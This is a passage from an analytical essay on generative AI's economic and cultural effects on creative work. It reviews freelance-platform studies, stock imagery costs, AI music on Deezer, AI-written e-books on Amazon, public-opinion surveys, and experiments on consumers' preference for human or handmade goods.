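Photography is an earlier and gentler case. Before 1839, a family that wanted a small likeness had to hire a painter, often a specialist in miniatures. The camera made likenesses much quicker and cheaper, and because sitters usually paid for their own portraits, they got the saving. Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that miniature painting was photography's real victim, and that most miniaturists had become professional photographers by 1840. He gave no count, and the date looks too early for a process made public only in 1839. But unlike cinema violinists, whose skills were no help in operating a projector, painters had a plausible way into the new trade. They knew how to pose and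 light a sitter, and studios needed people to retouch and colour prints.

### Freelance writing and illustration

The first good records of generative AI's effect on pay came from online platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. The platforms keep a history of every job, so researchers can compare work that AI does well with work it does badly, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected all freelance work equally, such as a general slump.

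Early estimates of generative AI's effect on freelance work differed considerably. Writing freelancers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release, according to a study summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports another study, which found that, relative to more manual work, postings fell by 21% for writing and coding work that AI could automate and by 17% for image creation. The first study measured losses per freelancer, and the second measured them across the market. If some freelancers leave, those who stay share the remaining jobs, so each loses less than the market as a whole.

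*From Producing to Validating* (2026) reviews research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, and possibly worse. A good illustrator can charge more than an average one partly because the work is visibly better, and a generator may make that difference less noticeable to clients. But later work found that in occupations that AI assists, demand rose for skilled workers, such as machine learning programmers, and fell for novices.

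Demand for freelance writing continued to fall. Over a recent two-year period, content-writing postings on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). Writing was also among the most common uses of ChatGPT, which suggests that former clients now use it instead of hiring writers. Work that needed specialised production or implementation held up better.

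Because postings fell overall as well, AI did not necessarily cause the whole decline in writing postings. If all postings fell by 10% and writing postings by 22%, for instance, 12 percentage points of the decline would be specific to writing. The other 10 could reflect tighter budgets, clients moving to other platforms, or AI's effect on other kinds of work. Even the 12 points could partly reflect other causes, such as a change in how companies advertise.

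The clients gained, since a chatbot subscription costs less than a writer. Readers mostly saved nothing, because they had never paid for the product descriptions or company blogs. They could gain only if the company passed on its savings by lowering the price of something else.

### Stock pictures

Stock agencies license ready-made pictures for uses such as websites and brochures. They usually paid the photographer between 15% and 40% of each licence fee, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023).

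Generating a picture costs far less. *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (Naseh, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports making pictures comparable to those of premium stock agencies for 23 to 27 cents each. Some alternatives were even cheaper. In October 2022 NovelAI offered unlimited anime-style pictures for $25. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) describes how somebody then leaked NovelAI's software, which let anyone make such pictures at home for free.

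A customer who generates a picture instead of buying a $10 stock photo licence saves nearly $10. The photographer loses up to $4 and the agency at least $6, so agencies had their own financial reasons to act early. In 2022 Shutterstock, one of the largest agencies, announced that it would work with OpenAI, ban pictures made with other companies' generators, and set up a fund to pay artists whose work had trained the software.

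These are the costs of making pictures, but market prices can stay higher. A seller who makes a picture for 25 cents may still charge $10 for it, much as the owner of the patented shirt machine kept the price at 40 coins. A high price is harder to sustain for pictures because rival sellers and customers can use the same software.

### Streaming

Generative AI has greatly increased the supply of new music but apparently has had little effect on what people listen to. The French streaming service Deezer uses software to detect fully AI-generated tracks among its uploads. In July 2026, such tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads for the first time but only a small share of listening, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) put the number at about 90,000 a day,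 which would be nearly 33 million a year.

Deezer's own rules help keep AI-generated songs' share of plays low. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October Deezer had excluded more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations and was about to let users hide them from searches as well. Because Deezer's listeners mostly have to find these songs themselves, the low share of plays doesn't show how people would respond if a service recommended machine-made songs like any others. The ballad that reached No. 1 in Korea did so on a service that didn't label it as AI.

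Fraud makes play counts an even worse measure. Someone can upload thousands of generated tracks, have software play each one a few times, and collect royalties from the shared pool without anyone hearing the music. This takes money from human musicians and gives listeners nothing. In July, Deezer said it would delete tracks linked to fraud, along with tracks that nobody had played for months.

Listeners often don't know when music is AI-generated. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people did have some. If both figures described the same group, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their playlists, but the groups differ somewhat, and a single track is enough to put a person among the 57%. Still, many people have evidently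 saved a machine-made song because they liked it, without having formed a view about a machine making it.

The companies that sell music generators gained from this, as did some of their users. Subscribers got more songs than anyone could hear, but their price did not fall, as with the playlist described earlier.

### Genre fiction on Amazon

In the most detailed study so far, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 14,419 self-published e-books released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The sample covered romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre fiction. They ran the full text of each book through an AI-writing detector and matched it to daily sales data from one of the five largest publishers. None of the books included a disclosure about whether AI had written any of the text.

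A book counted as substantially AI-written if the program flagged more than 25% of its passages. Such books made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue in the period around their release. An earlier study, which examined only short previews, also found that AI-written books sold worse and got lower ratings. But the share of sales going to substantially AI-written books grew from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

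In the study, the catalogue of released books was 38.3 times as large by early 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, while quarterly revenue was only 8.9 times as high. Part of the catalogue's growth reflects the sample's start in January 2023, because the first quarter includes only books released that quarter. If authors had released the same number every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown thirteenfold. Quarterly releases over the whole period averaged about three times the first quarter's number. Old books also sell less than new ones, so average revenue per book would have fallen as the catalogue aged, even without AI.

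To make the comparison fairer, Chakrabarty and colleagues also compare books at the same age, counting advance orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale. Revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it was lower in seven of the eight, so the decline was not just the result of thousands of weak-selling AI books lowering the average while other books earned as much as before.

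Fantasy and horror, the genre that AI reached latest and least, was the exception, with revenue per human-written book rising by 35%. This is consistent with AI books taking sales from human ones, but one genre is weak evidence, and tastes may have moved towards fantasy. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, and more human authors may have entered the crowded genres at the same time. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that their comparisons can't prove causation.

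Of 385 authors who released more AI-written books after their first, 287 published more each month than before. The best-selling AI-written book sold 80,431 copies in its first year and took in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. That is about $8 a copy, so a near-zero price doesn't explain its sales.

Readers in general didn't pay less. Over the three years, revenue in the sample grew 8.9-fold and copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so the average price per copy rose by about 22%. Part of that increase may reflect low introductory prices in the first quarter, when every book in the sample was new. Books with substantial AI text were only about 8% cheaper than books with none. Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's lending service, pay the same fee whichever books they borrow, but they may have gained more choice, which could matter to someone who reads three romances a week.

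AI could compete here partly because popular genre fiction already relies heavily on familiar phrasing. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book consisted of rare expressions that had already appeared in a few other books. These expressions made up 41.6% of the best-selling AI-written books, 37.2% of the best-selling self-published books with no AI text, and 19.1% of fiction that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. This kind of competition may therefore threaten prize-winning novelists less than writers of sports romances.

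Many of these books were good enough, as products, to find buyers. But the sales don't show that romance readers approve of machine-written novels, because nobody told buyers who or what had written the books.

### Creative work beside cloth

Generated work differs most clearly from cloth in how much the final buyer saves. Mechanisation made cloth and nails much cheaper for the people who bought them, but no audience for generated work has saved nearly as much. Subscribers to music services pay the same, readers of genre fiction pay slightly more, and readers of company websites paid nothing to begin with. The large savings go to clients, such as a firm that needs a product description or a picture for a brochure. Client and audience needn't be separate in all creative work, since the sitter for a portrait both paid for the picture and kept it.

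The change was also much faster than in weaving, where hand looms stayed in use for decades alongside power looms. Cinemas dismissed half their musicians in two years. In the Amazon sample, AI-written books went from almost nothing to a fifth of sales in just over three years. A song or a book needs no factory, and a writer in any country can start using the software on the day it comes out.

Fast adoption hasn't yet caused losses as large as the weavers'. The purchasing power of weavers' pay fell by about three quarters, while freelance writers' monthly earnings fell by 5% in the early study. But that study measured the first effects of software much weaker than today's, and later job postings suggest a further decline. It also left out anyone who had quit and people who would have become writers but now won't.

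Displaced makers today can use the machine themselves, an option the cinema musicians lacked. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used generative AI for work. Sixteen said it was replacing human freelancers, and 13 of those 16 used it anyway. Ten of the 11 who worked in design and media used it. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, but they do illustrate why using AI may not protect a maker's income. Mostafizur Rahman, a designer, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most. If clients come to pay only for the time a logo takes, a designer working eight-hour days would have to sell roughly a hundred times as many logos to earn the same.

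## Surveys of which work people want machines to do

Sales can't show whether buyers approve of machine-made work if the buyers don't know how it was made, but researchers can ask them in surveys. The answers depend on whose work the question is about, since people may feel differently about a stranger's job, their own job, a task they do at home and a song they might listen to.

### Other people's jobs

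In October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School published the broadest survey of bystanders, in which they asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. *Drawing the Line* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Each person read the official titles and descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and said whether AI should help with the core tasks, and whether it should take them over completely. They answered once for AI as it was then, and again for an imagined AI that outperforms people "at a much lower cost".

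Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that most raters supported automation in 30% of the occupations with existing AI, and in 58% with an imagined AI. Support for AI as a helper was already about 94% with existing AI, so it could hardly rise.

Riley concludes that most resistance comes from doubts about whether AI can do the work. That is a reasonable reading, but the method may exaggerate the change. Asking people the same question twice, with one new assumption, can lead them to think their answer should change. The imagined AI was also both better and cheaper, so the results can't separate the appeal of a lower price from that of better work. The question also mentioned the savings but not what would happen to the workers.

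Friis and Riley also measured what they call moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. People rated seven statements for each occupation, including one about feeling betrayed on learning that the job involved AI. The seven ratings were averaged into a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Friis and Riley classed an occupation as repugnant to automate only if the entire 95% confidence interval around its average score, roughly the range where the true average probably lies, was above 4.

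About 12% of the occupations (some 110) met that standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, lists the extremes. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest, at 2.17.

The Harvard Business School article *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) also lists artists and funeral directors in the protected 12%. Since athletes had the fifth-highest score, artists must have scored between 4 and 5.52. The public therefore treats art as special, but it is more protective of clergy and childminders. Most of the top five do work in which, philosophers have argued, a client may want a relationship or someone to answer for a decision. These jobs are also closer to Imas's relational sector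 than to the arts.

The public does not accept the automation of all physical work either. Bakers were among the occupations that most people would not automate even if AI did the job better and more cheaply. For cashiers and conveyor operators, however, people already accepted more automation than AI could provide.

Some low scores may reflect history more than the work itself. Switchboard operators scored 2.52, but machines took over most of their work decades ago, and people who have never spoken to an operator are unlikely to miss one. If callers in 1920 would have given a higher score, part of the difference between clerks' and artists' scores arises because machines have already changed clerks' jobs and are only starting to change artists' jobs.

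The position of any single occupation is uncertain because each had only about 25 raters. If 13 of 25 people favour automating a job, one change of mind removes the majority. The repugnance scale also partly repeats the opposition it is supposed to explain, since it measures how firmly people refuse automation but not why. One of its statements is that the job "should remain off-limits to machines" no matter how advanced AI becomes, and anyone who agrees with that will oppose automating the job.

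Friis and Riley found that the jobs in which people resist AI tend to pay more, and that they employ a disproportionate number of white and female workers. This gives some support to AbuMusab's suspicion that the public worries most about automation when it reaches the educated. Childcare workers fit that view poorly, since they are badly paid but rank near the top of the list of jobs in which people resist AI.

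Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, looked more directly at reasons by having 589 Americans judge 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) together predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. All five contributed, so people can object to a use because it seems dishonest or unnatural, not only because its risks outweigh its benefits. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds because it describes differences between uses, not between people. Respondents may also call a use unnatural because they already dislike it.

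People give more pessimistic answers when the questions are broader. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll by Elon University from May 2026, in which 64% of respondents agreed that "by replacing human beings in most tasks", AI will undermine people's sense of purpose, while 36% preferred a statement that it will help people find more purpose by freeing them from "most routine tasks". Respondents had to choose one statement, although the two describe different futures. Someone could believe both that losing most tasks would be bad for people and that losing the routine ones would be good for them.

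### The worker's own tasks

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Together, the workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs. Each worker first talked about the job in a short recorded interview, then considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

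The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. People in those fields still wanted help with the tedious parts of their work. One hoped AI would make the workflow less repetitive but added "No content creation", and another would use it for project management but never to replace artists.

Across all the occupations, when workers were open to automating a task, 69% of their responses cited wanting time for more valuable work, and nearly half cited repetitiveness. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose loss might threaten their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, since −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and they are similar in size. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that makers' objections are only about income or only about enjoyment.

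When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fear or some other negative feeling. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% (about 5% of all the workers) thought it lacked human qualities. Most people apparently don't think first of process value when they think about AI at work, though it seems to matter more to those in the arts.

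Of the 104 occupations Shao and colleagues studied, editing was the only one in which workers mostly wanted human involvement to remain essential. Proofreaders also work on other people's text, but the AI experts consulted for the study thought an AI could handle most proofreading tasks alone.

These figures can't show whether people view machine-made songs differently from machine-made shirts. Shao and colleagues included only tasks that people can do on a computer and left out robots, so they compared illustrators with accountants and programmers, not with weavers or welders.

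Two studies from 2026 used another survey, in which 202 American workers rated 171 computer tasks they knew well from their own jobs. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI is reaching the parts of a job that people like, which was essentially Maciejewska's complaint. They had a language model, GPT-4o, imitate the workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They then compared tasks that patents suggest AI is likely to affect with those it is less likely to affect.

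The tasks AI was likely to affect scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. Other tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships. But when Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the human ratings, the result for creativity did not hold up, although the other six did. There is therefore better evidence that AI is reaching enjoyable work than that it is reaching creative work. The differences could also be small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

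In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used the human ratings to study tasks that workers find pointless. Workers rated their agreement with statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". Their wish to hand a task to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when the task felt one standard deviation more pointless than average (more pointless than roughly five tasks in six). They also thought such tasks needed less human involvement.

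Workers' feelings about tasks varied within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful. Workers found some tasks pointless, including processing loan applications and drafting legal documents. Legal drafting is a form of writing, so a love of writing doesn't seem to extend to everything people write.

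People in creative jobs also accept AI for some parts of their own work and not others. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. A marketer called Bella (a pseudonym) would use AI to extend an existing promotional image but not to create a whole show poster, which she thought would take away "the integrity of art itself". An academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write it, because then the lecture would not be her own contribution. Both accepted AI as an aid but not as a replacement, even though it would have been doing much the same kind of work in either case.

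### Travel plans, recipes and pictures

Maciejewska compared chores and art within one person's life. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues made almost the same comparison in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). They surveyed 289 American adults with experience of using AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated how much of one randomly chosen task from each area they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). They answered as potential users, about tasks they would otherwise do themselves or could pay a service to do.

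| Area of life | Average share to hand over (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Creative work ranked second from the bottom, but only 0.16 points below household tasks and almost level with workplace tasks. Given how widely the answers varied in a sample of 289, the 0.16-point gap could plausibly be chance. People would also typically pay the same amount, $10, for a one-off automated service in either creative work or household management. Mental health stood out most clearly from the other categories, with 31.8% of answers about its tasks being "none", compared with 18.3% for creative tasks.

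This counts against a sharp line between art and other work, at least for people's own use. It also suggests that the 17.1% in Shao and colleagues' survey, which is based on counting tasks whose average passed the midpoint, may make the divide among workers look sharper than it is. If Wheeler and colleagues had sorted their nine areas the same way, household tasks would have counted as wanted and creative tasks as unwanted, although the two averages are almost the same. The two groups also had different things at stake, since a professional designer who lets a machine do a drawing may lose a fee, while somebody who wants a picture for a party invitation does not.

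The sample probably makes the creative gap look smaller than it would be among the public. About 62% of participants felt positive about AI, and 54% used language models at least daily. Wheeler and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People who had avoided AI entirely, perhaps because of what it does to artists, were not eligible.

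The household tasks included finding recipes and adjusting the lighting and heating, which software can already do, but not laundry or dishes. Few people hate choosing a recipe as much as scrubbing a pan, and many enjoy choosing one. If the survey had included a robot that washed the dishes, the household average might well have been higher.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how worried people were that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. With other factors held equal, going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowered the amount of automation people wanted by about 0.3 points, while going from no trust in the AI to complete trust raised it by about 1.9. Fulfilment matters, but far less than whether people think the machine will do a good job. The analysis averaged across all nine areas, so it can't show whether fulfilment matters more for painting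 than for budgeting.

Few participants wanted the AI to do either everything or nothing. They described in their own words how it should work, and 66% of the usable answers mentioned help or collaboration, 48% mentioned having it carry out the task, and many mentioned both. One person wanted it to find free times for an appointment but ask for approval before confirming.

### Paintings, songs and films

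Audiences, by contrast, don't have to give up doing anything themselves. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, describes a national poll that put respondents in the audience's position. For the question about art, they had to imagine a painting they "really like" and then imagine finding out that AI had made it.

In the Pew Research Center poll, 49% said they would like the painting less and 48% said their view would not change. For a song, 38% would like it less and 58% would not change their view. Because the question is about a work the person already likes, poor quality can't easily explain the drop. The question is a hypothetical version of the experiments in which researchers change the label on a work, and people may not react to a real label as they predict.

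A news article written by AI did worse than either, with 56% saying they would think less of it. Readers have a practical reason to care how news is produced, since they usually can't check the facts themselves. Discomfort with AI-made content therefore extends beyond art, and within art it depends on the kind of work, since a clear majority would still like the song just as much.

A Morning Consult poll of 2,244 American adults found that only just over half were willing to listen to AI music, even from their favourite artist, according to Malay Mail (2025). More than 66% had never knowingly listened to any, though some of them may have heard it unawares, since many streaming users have AI tracks in their playlists without realising it. MarketingProfs' *More Concerned Than Excited* reports a separate survey of 5,023 adults, in which 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able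 to tell whether a person or an AI had made something, but 53% were not confident that they could.

Opinion also varies between uses of AI in the same film. For *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), YouGov asked 1,106 American adults in October 2025 which uses were acceptable. Respondents were answering as bystanders, although most presumably watch films too.

| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
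|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Dubbing into other languages | 52% | 27% |
| Editing footage | 45% | 34% |
| Generating a narrator's voice | 42% | 39% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% |
| Composing the score | 37% | 44% |

People accepted AI in visual effects by almost three to one, even though effects are skilled creative work and employ many artists. They were much more doubtful about using AI for the score. One explanation is that audiences have long thought of effects as something computers do, but imagine a composer as a person expressing something. Another is that they know less about the people who make effects. If either is right, many people are judging the work by how aware they are of the person who made it.

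People also dislike the use of AI in advertising. *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (Ray, 2026) reports a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which 49% viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively and 19% positively. People were more accepting when AI supported creativity than when it replaced people's images and voices. Respect for art can't explain much of this dislike, because hardly anyone treasures advertisements as art. More likely explanations are fear of being misled and the fact that viewers rarely get any of the money the advertiser saves.

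### AI with an artist in charge

Much of this evidence suggests that people object less when AI helps someone than when it works alone. The novelist Deni Ellis Béchard and the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman surveyed 150 people in the United States about this through Prolific, as they explain in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*. Each person named a favourite work of art, such as *The Starry Night* or *Gilmore Girls*, and imagined learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. Just over 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more.

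The share who would like the work less is higher than in the Pew poll, but the question was also harsher. It concerned a person's favourite work rather than a painting they liked, and it ruled out even human actors. The survey covered only 150 people, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

Béchard and Kreiman also asked whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists. About 42% said yes, but only if the person gives the AI significant guidance. Another 13% said yes without conditions, 31% said no, and 13% were unsure. The researchers conclude that people are open to AI art when an artist guides it heavily. The answers fit that conclusion but don't quite establish it, because the question was about who counts as an artist, and someone who denies a prompt writer that title might still enjoy the picture.

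The preference for guidance matches what makers say. The marketer who would extend an image with AI but not generate a poster made a similar distinction. The preference also matches how people describe their own use of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots help their creativity than think chatbots hurt it. But software that helps a songwriter may also replace a singer, as with the Korean ballad, and none of these surveys asked people to consider both effects.

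### Opinions that cost nothing

Riley warns that it is easy to support automation in a thought experiment, and that people may become less comfortable "when it actually starts happening". His respondents were mostly judging strangers' jobs. In *What is Work For?* (2026), workers in Britain and the United States rated AI as worse for society than for themselves. Either they have absorbed a gloomy public debate that doesn't match their own experience, or they underestimate the risk to their own jobs. The same people could therefore give different answers to a poll about "society" and a poll about "your job".

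People may also adjust their answers to suit whoever will see them. Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, as reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. Their chance of a longer contract depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often, and their work got worse. People who use AI less when an evaluator can see it might also understate how much they like it in a survey. Anonymous online questionnaires reduce that pressure, but respondents may still want to see themselves as people who support artists.

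Listening data is an imperfect check on what people say in surveys. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that AI songs accounted for less than 3% of streams on Deezer, and that most of those streams were fraudulent. If half the public were really willing to listen to them, one would expect far more streams, but Deezer's listeners mostly have to find such songs themselves.

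The most serious weakness of these surveys is that respondents don't have to pay for what they say they want. A person can say that bakers should be human and then buy a factory loaf because it is half the price. She needn't be a hypocrite, since she may sincerely want bakers to keep their work, but not enough to pay double for bread. Friis and Riley told people that the imagined AI was much cheaper, but nobody had to pay the difference to keep a human in the job.

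## Experiments on buyers' preference for human labour in goods and services

Experiments can bring people closer to a real purchase than most surveys do. Researchers describe two versions of the same thing, one made by a person and one by a machine, and either ask people which they would choose or take binding bids. Several of these experiments used ordinary goods such as glasses, mugs and T-shirts.

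### Tattoos, skulls and glasses

In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed. The students could choose a human (a tattooist for getting a tattoo, a doctor for removing one) or a robot supervised by that human. All were told that both options had given identical results in the past. On a scale from 1 (robot) to 6 (human), the average preference was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3.5, so people leaned towards a human in both cases, but much more strongly for getting a tattoo.

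The researchers attribute the difference to symbolic value, which is what people express about themselves through a product, as distinct from what the product does. People can use a new tattoo to express something about themselves, but they only need a tattoo removal to work. The two procedures also differ in other ways, however. For instance, people may trust doctors and tattooists to different degrees.

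A second experiment therefore kept the product the same and changed only its purpose. The researchers asked 322 people to imagine being a doctor who wanted a printed poster of a skull, either to decorate the office or to explain anatomy to patients. They showed participants two skulls side by side and told them that a person had designed one and an algorithm the other. They swapped these labels between participants so that the drawings couldn't explain the result.

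For decoration, the right-hand poster scored 4.39 out of 7 when people thought a human had designed it and 2.31 when they thought an algorithm had, a gap of about 2.1 points. For teaching, the scores were 4.30 and 3.25, a gap of about 1.1. A machine had printed both posters, so the preference can't have depended on a poster being made by hand. A third experiment, which offered 402 people a choice between a human painter and a drawing robot, gave similar gaps of 2.3 and 1.0.

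It is doubtful that the second experiment shows a dislike of machine work for symbolic products, as Granulo and colleagues conclude. They base this on the finding that the poster's purpose changed the scores only when the algorithm's poster was on the right. But everyone was choosing between one human poster and one machine poster, so rating one lower meant rating the other higher. In the third experiment, the purpose mattered mostly when the human poster was on the right.

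The fourth experiment found the same division within a single product, glasses. The 201 participants imagined that they had found either frames or lenses that suited them perfectly, and that robots or people could make them for the same price. Preference for human work averaged 4.47 out of 6 for frames, which people wear partly as a fashion accessory, and 3.69 for lenses, which was not statistically different from indifference.

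An article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, later said that participants preferred machine-made lenses. In fact, the average slightly favoured human-made ones. Puntoni said in the article that people are willing to pay more for the human touch when they buy for symbolic reasons. These experiments don't show that, because the glasses cost the same whoever made them and nobody had to pay for a tattoo or a poster.

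### How much the wish for uniqueness explains

Granulo and colleagues think people want human work for symbolic products because they want those products to be unique, and they expect a robot to turn out identical ones. To test this, the third experiment also measured each person's need for uniqueness on a scale from 1 to 5. Their results imply that the human label changed a poster's score by

$$1.04 + 1.28D - 0.21N + 0.72DN$$

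points, where $D$ is 1 for a decoration and 0 for a teaching aid, and $N$ is how far the person's need for uniqueness lies above the average.

For someone with an average need for uniqueness, the label added 1.04 points when the poster was a teaching aid and 2.32 when it was a decoration. For someone whose need was one point above average, it added 0.83 and 2.83, and for someone one point below, 1.25 and 1.81. The difference between the two uses grew with the need for uniqueness, which supports the explanation. The support is not very firm, since the 95% confidence interval for the last term in the formula runs from 0.04 to 1.41. The formula also implies that people with little need for uniqueness still preferred the human poster, even for teaching anatomy, so they must have had some other reason.

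The glasses experiment supports the same conclusion. People wanted frames to be more "original", "uncommon", "special" and "atypical" than lenses, and the researchers estimate that this explains about 0.22 of the 0.78-point difference between frames and lenses in preference for human work. Love, quality, the importance of the component and beliefs about how manufacturers usually make it had no detectable effect. The researchers measured the wish for uniqueness but did not change it, so something related to it could be the real cause. They also didn't ask about precision, which people may want in a lens and expect from a robot.

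### Made with love

Christoph Fuchs had earlier studied handmade goods with Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer, and found a different cause. In *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), participants imagined buying someone close to them a gift such as a mug, soap, a leather item or stationery. They favoured handmade versions, and many would pay up to 17% more for handmade items in general. The researchers attribute much of this "handmade effect" to a feeling that the product contains its maker's love, even when the buyer doesn't know who made it.

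People were more inclined to buy handmade products as gifts for loved ones, but not as gifts for more distant recipients. They also paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. The explanation that handmade products convey love held up when the researchers accounted for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride. But some of the handmade items carried hearts or the words "made with love", so part of the evidence is about the packaging as much as the handwork.

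In the glasses experiment, uniqueness mattered and love did not, while for gifts it was the other way round. These results needn't conflict, because people may want a human maker for different reasons depending on what they are buying and for whom. One of the questions about love asked people whether the frame of their glasses "should be full of love", which fits poorly with glasses they buy for themselves.

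Researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) ran a close variant of the gift study. According to QUT's *Made with Love*, participants in the first of two online studies imagined buying a gift for a loved one and saw a photograph of the same mug. One group was told that it was handmade, another that it was machine-made, and a third nothing about how it was made. The word "handmade" was more likely to persuade people who take their time over a purchase, while people who like to decide quickly would still buy handmade goods but didn't need the story behind them. The researchers note in SheThePeople's *Does 'Made With Love' Really Sell?* that Amazon and IKEA now sell handmade products, so the appeal extends well beyond small workshops.

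A 17% premium would rarely keep a potter in business. If a factory mug costs 10 coins, a buyer with that preference would pay up to 11.70 for a handmade one. A potter who needs 25 coins to cover the hour she spends on a mug can sell only to the few people whose preference is much stronger.

### People who find meaning in chores

At home, the person who does a chore often also decides whether to buy a machine to do it. *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products* (de Bellis, Johar and Poletti, 2023) studies devices that do a whole chore without help, such as robot vacuums and cooking machines. It examines how far people's attitudes to these devices depend on the meaning they find in working with their hands.

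In a first survey, 1,004 Swiss residents rated how much they would like to win various autonomous and conventional products in a lottery. Three winners later received one of the products they had rated highly, so respondents had some reason to answer honestly. People who found cooking and cleaning more meaningful had a weaker preference for the autonomous products, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in preferences. Owners of a cooking machine also found less meaning in such tasks than the general population did. This could be because people who dislike cooking buy the machine, or because owners lose interest in cooking.

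An experiment with 728 North Americans gives better evidence of the direction of the effect. Participants first described a manual task that had been meaningful to them, or one that had not, and then rated a vacuum cleaner or lawn mower. Those who had recalled a meaningful task rated a fully autonomous device at 5.01 out of 7, compared with 5.56 among the others. Ratings for a manual device were almost identical, at 3.84 and 3.87. Thinking about meaningful work therefore made people a little less keen on the autonomous device, but it still scored more than a point higher than the manual one.

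Another experiment, with 405 people, included the two chores that Joanna Maciejewska wanted AI to do. Participants rated how much each chore defined who they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Laundry scored 3.02 and dishes 3.04, compared with 3.95 for cooking. This fits her remark, since few people seem to consider laundry part of who they are.

But a chore can feel meaningful without being part of someone's identity. The same participants rated an imaginary dishwasher that would also clear the table, load itself and put the dishes away. Those who had recalled a meaningful manual task liked it less than the others. The result for cooking was similar, though the evidence for each task on its own is borderline.

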